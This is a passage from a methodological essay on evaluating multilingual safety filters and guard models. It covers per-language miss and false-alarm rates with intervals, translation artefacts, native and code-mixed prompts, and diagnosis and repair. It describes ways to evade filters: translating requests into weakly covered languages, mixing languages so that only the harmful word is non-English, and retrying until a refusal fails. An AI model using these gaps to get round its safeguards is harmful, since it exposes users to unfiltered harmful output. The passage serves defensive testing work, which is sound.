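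The test may also cover fewer languages than the group names suggest. The overall averages match those we would get from the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark that *HaloGuard 1.0* also uses. If the scores come from those languages, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai, although the training data covers 46 languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Yoruba.

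*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often changing the language changes a guard's verdict on an AI agent. For six guards with under 13 billion parameters, verdicts changed more often than in a placebo comparison, by an average of 0.8 percentage points in French, 2.5 in Turkish, 2.8 in Swahili and 3.2 in Amharic. Two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no change in any group of languages. The increases for the smaller guards are below the gaps in the HaloGuard results. Developers also need to know whether each changed verdict is a new miss or a new false alarm.

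### Error rates with intervals

A claim that a filter works in a language should begin with both error rates in that language, missed harm and false alarms, at the threshold the developer will actually use. Each rate needs an interval. If the filter misses none of $n$ harmful prompts, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

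If the filter misses none of 100 prompts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a miss. If the filter misses 5 of 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

Pooling languages gives a narrower confidence interval, but the pooled average may not match the miss rate in any of them. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests in 19 languages and 30% in a twentieth, the average is about 2.5%. The filter protects speakers of the twentieth language much less, and anyone who wants to get around it can translate their requests into that language.

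Collecting several answers to each prompt is useful but does not replace testing more prompts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten answers to each MultiJail prompt all concern the same request, so they are not ten independent tests of the model's safety in Thai. They do show how consistent the model is, and refusals were less consistent in low-resource languages. Consistency matters because people can ask again. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

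Measuring false alarms requires two kinds of harmless prompts: ordinary requests and requests that resemble harmful ones. An early version of HaloGuard shows why the ordinary requests matter. Its developers had translated only the harmful training prompts, so the model learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. This version could still have scored very well on a test containing only harmful Chinese prompts.

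### Translated, native and mixed-language prompts

Translated prompts let researchers compare the same request across languages, but a bad translation can make a harmful request harmless. In MultiJail, one translation of "hot-wire a car" means "warm a car", so whether a model answers or refuses that prompt isn't evidence of how safe it is. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and the raters found noticeable or serious problems in 11% of them.

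Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, so bad translations are not the main reason that particular prompts are harder in particular languages, although they do produce some of the most extreme cases. Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of $\tau$ had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some of these 12 prompts mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, and others seemed less threatening in the target language.

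Automatic checks on translations can fail in the languages that most need them. The HaloGuard developers used a language model to check that translated prompts kept their harmful intent. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate, so the developers switched off the model check for several African languages.

A test should therefore also include prompts that native speakers write from scratch, covering local slang, laws and targets. Localising English prompts, as Oppong and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because the requests still come from an English list. The results for CREST suggest that native material is somewhat harder. On IndicSafe, which contains prompts written for Indian languages and cultures, the larger model scored 81.8, compared with 84.9 on English translations of the same set.

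On another culturally specific benchmark, Cultural Kaleidoscope, it scored only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra take this as a sign of the limits of machine-translated data. But they tested an English-only guard on the same benchmark, so the benchmark is probably in English. If so, the problem may be unfamiliar cultural content, which would also affect people from those cultures who write in English.

Many people mix languages within a sentence, and tests on each language separately don't cover this. Bansal and Mishra used a red-teaming set of mixed-language requests, on which CREST scored 92.5. DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard, scored 53.1 on that set, compared with an average of 73.2 on six English benchmarks. HaloGuard's training translations are each in a single language, and its developers acknowledge that this leaves mixtures such as Hinglish (Hindi and English) only partly covered.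 A good test would vary which part of the request is in which language, because a filter that relies on the surrounding English may miss a harmful request if only the word that makes it harmful is in Tamil.

### Untested languages and new versions

No developer will test every language, so a safety claim should list the languages tested separately from those supported. CREST's good results in eleven untrained languages are some evidence about the rest. But Bansal and Mishra chose those eleven to represent their groups, and CREST might do worse on a language with unusual grammar or little text in XLM-R's training data than on the rest of its group. Testing a few of the remaining languages, chosen at random, would give a fairer estimate.

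The developer can then decide what to do when a request arrives in an untested language. Options include translating it into English before filtering, sending it to a stronger guard or limiting what the model will help with. Each can introduce its own errors. For example, if only the filter receives the translation, a mistranslation could hide the harm from the filter while the model still receives the original request.

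Test results also go out of date when the main model or the filter changes. Retraining the main model changes its internal states, so an old probe may no longer read them correctly. Retraining the probe can also change its performance, which Kramár and colleagues found depended considerably on the random starting point. A new version can also be better on average but worse for some users. Across all languages, HaloGuard's F1 rose from 86.1 in the smaller model to 88.0 in the larger one, but missed harm in the Southeast Asian group rose from 8.7% to 12.0%. Retesting only in English, where missed harm stayed at 0.3%, would not have revealed this.

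### Diagnosis, prediction and repair

Error rates can show that a filter fails in Nepali but not why. Interventions can help locate the failing step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, intervened on text instead of internal states, using two models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each harmful non-English prompt, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version. If poor reasoning caused the unsafe answers, this should have lowered the attack success rate. On MultiJail, the average rate over six languages barely changed, falling from 16.09% to 16.03% in Qwen3 8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% in Gemma 4 12B.

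They conclude that the models fail to use their reasoning when they write the answer. This is plausible, but such models often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, so the replacement may have been similar to the original, and a null result would then be uninformative. Another of their measurements suggests the diagnosis is incomplete. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of the Nepali prompts, but only 6.7% of the prompts led to an unsafe answer after reasoning that a judge considered safe. In most of the Nepali failures, the reasoning seems to have been unsafe too.

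Patching internal states could divide the process into finer steps and help predict which untested languages are at risk. A researcher could copy states from harmful requests in each new language into harmless English runs. Languages whose states rarely cause refusal would be the first candidates for full testing. To test these predictions, the researcher would have to make them before measuring refusal rates and compare them with simpler predictors, such as the amount of training text in each language.

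Behavioural data alone sets a fairly high standard. Without access to internal states, a statistical model by Zhang, Patel and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.875 when predicting which answers in a held-out language would be safe. This presumably worked because language models and prompts that are safe in some languages tend to be safe in others. But as with the invented probe, a good AUC doesn't give the error rate in the new language.

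The most practical use of a diagnosis may be to choose a repair:

| Finding in the new language | Repair to try first |
| --- | --- |
| The model can't separate harmful requests from look-alikes | More training text in the language, or translation before filtering |
| A probe separates them well, but all scores are shifted | A separate threshold for that language |
| The harm signal has the shared form but is weak | Safety training that strengthens it, using look-alikes as well |
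| English harm states don't cause refusal in that language | Training on refusals written in that language |
| A separate guard model fails | New training data for the guard |

According to Balani and Panda, Aziz and colleagues recovered much of the lost refusal in low-resource languages by resetting the decision threshold with a few examples from each language. Balani and Panda point out that this could succeed even if the underlying signal were weak, so the recovery doesn't show that the threshold was the problem. Whether the repair is a good one depends on how many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones the new threshold blocks, which a developer can measure without examining the model's internals.
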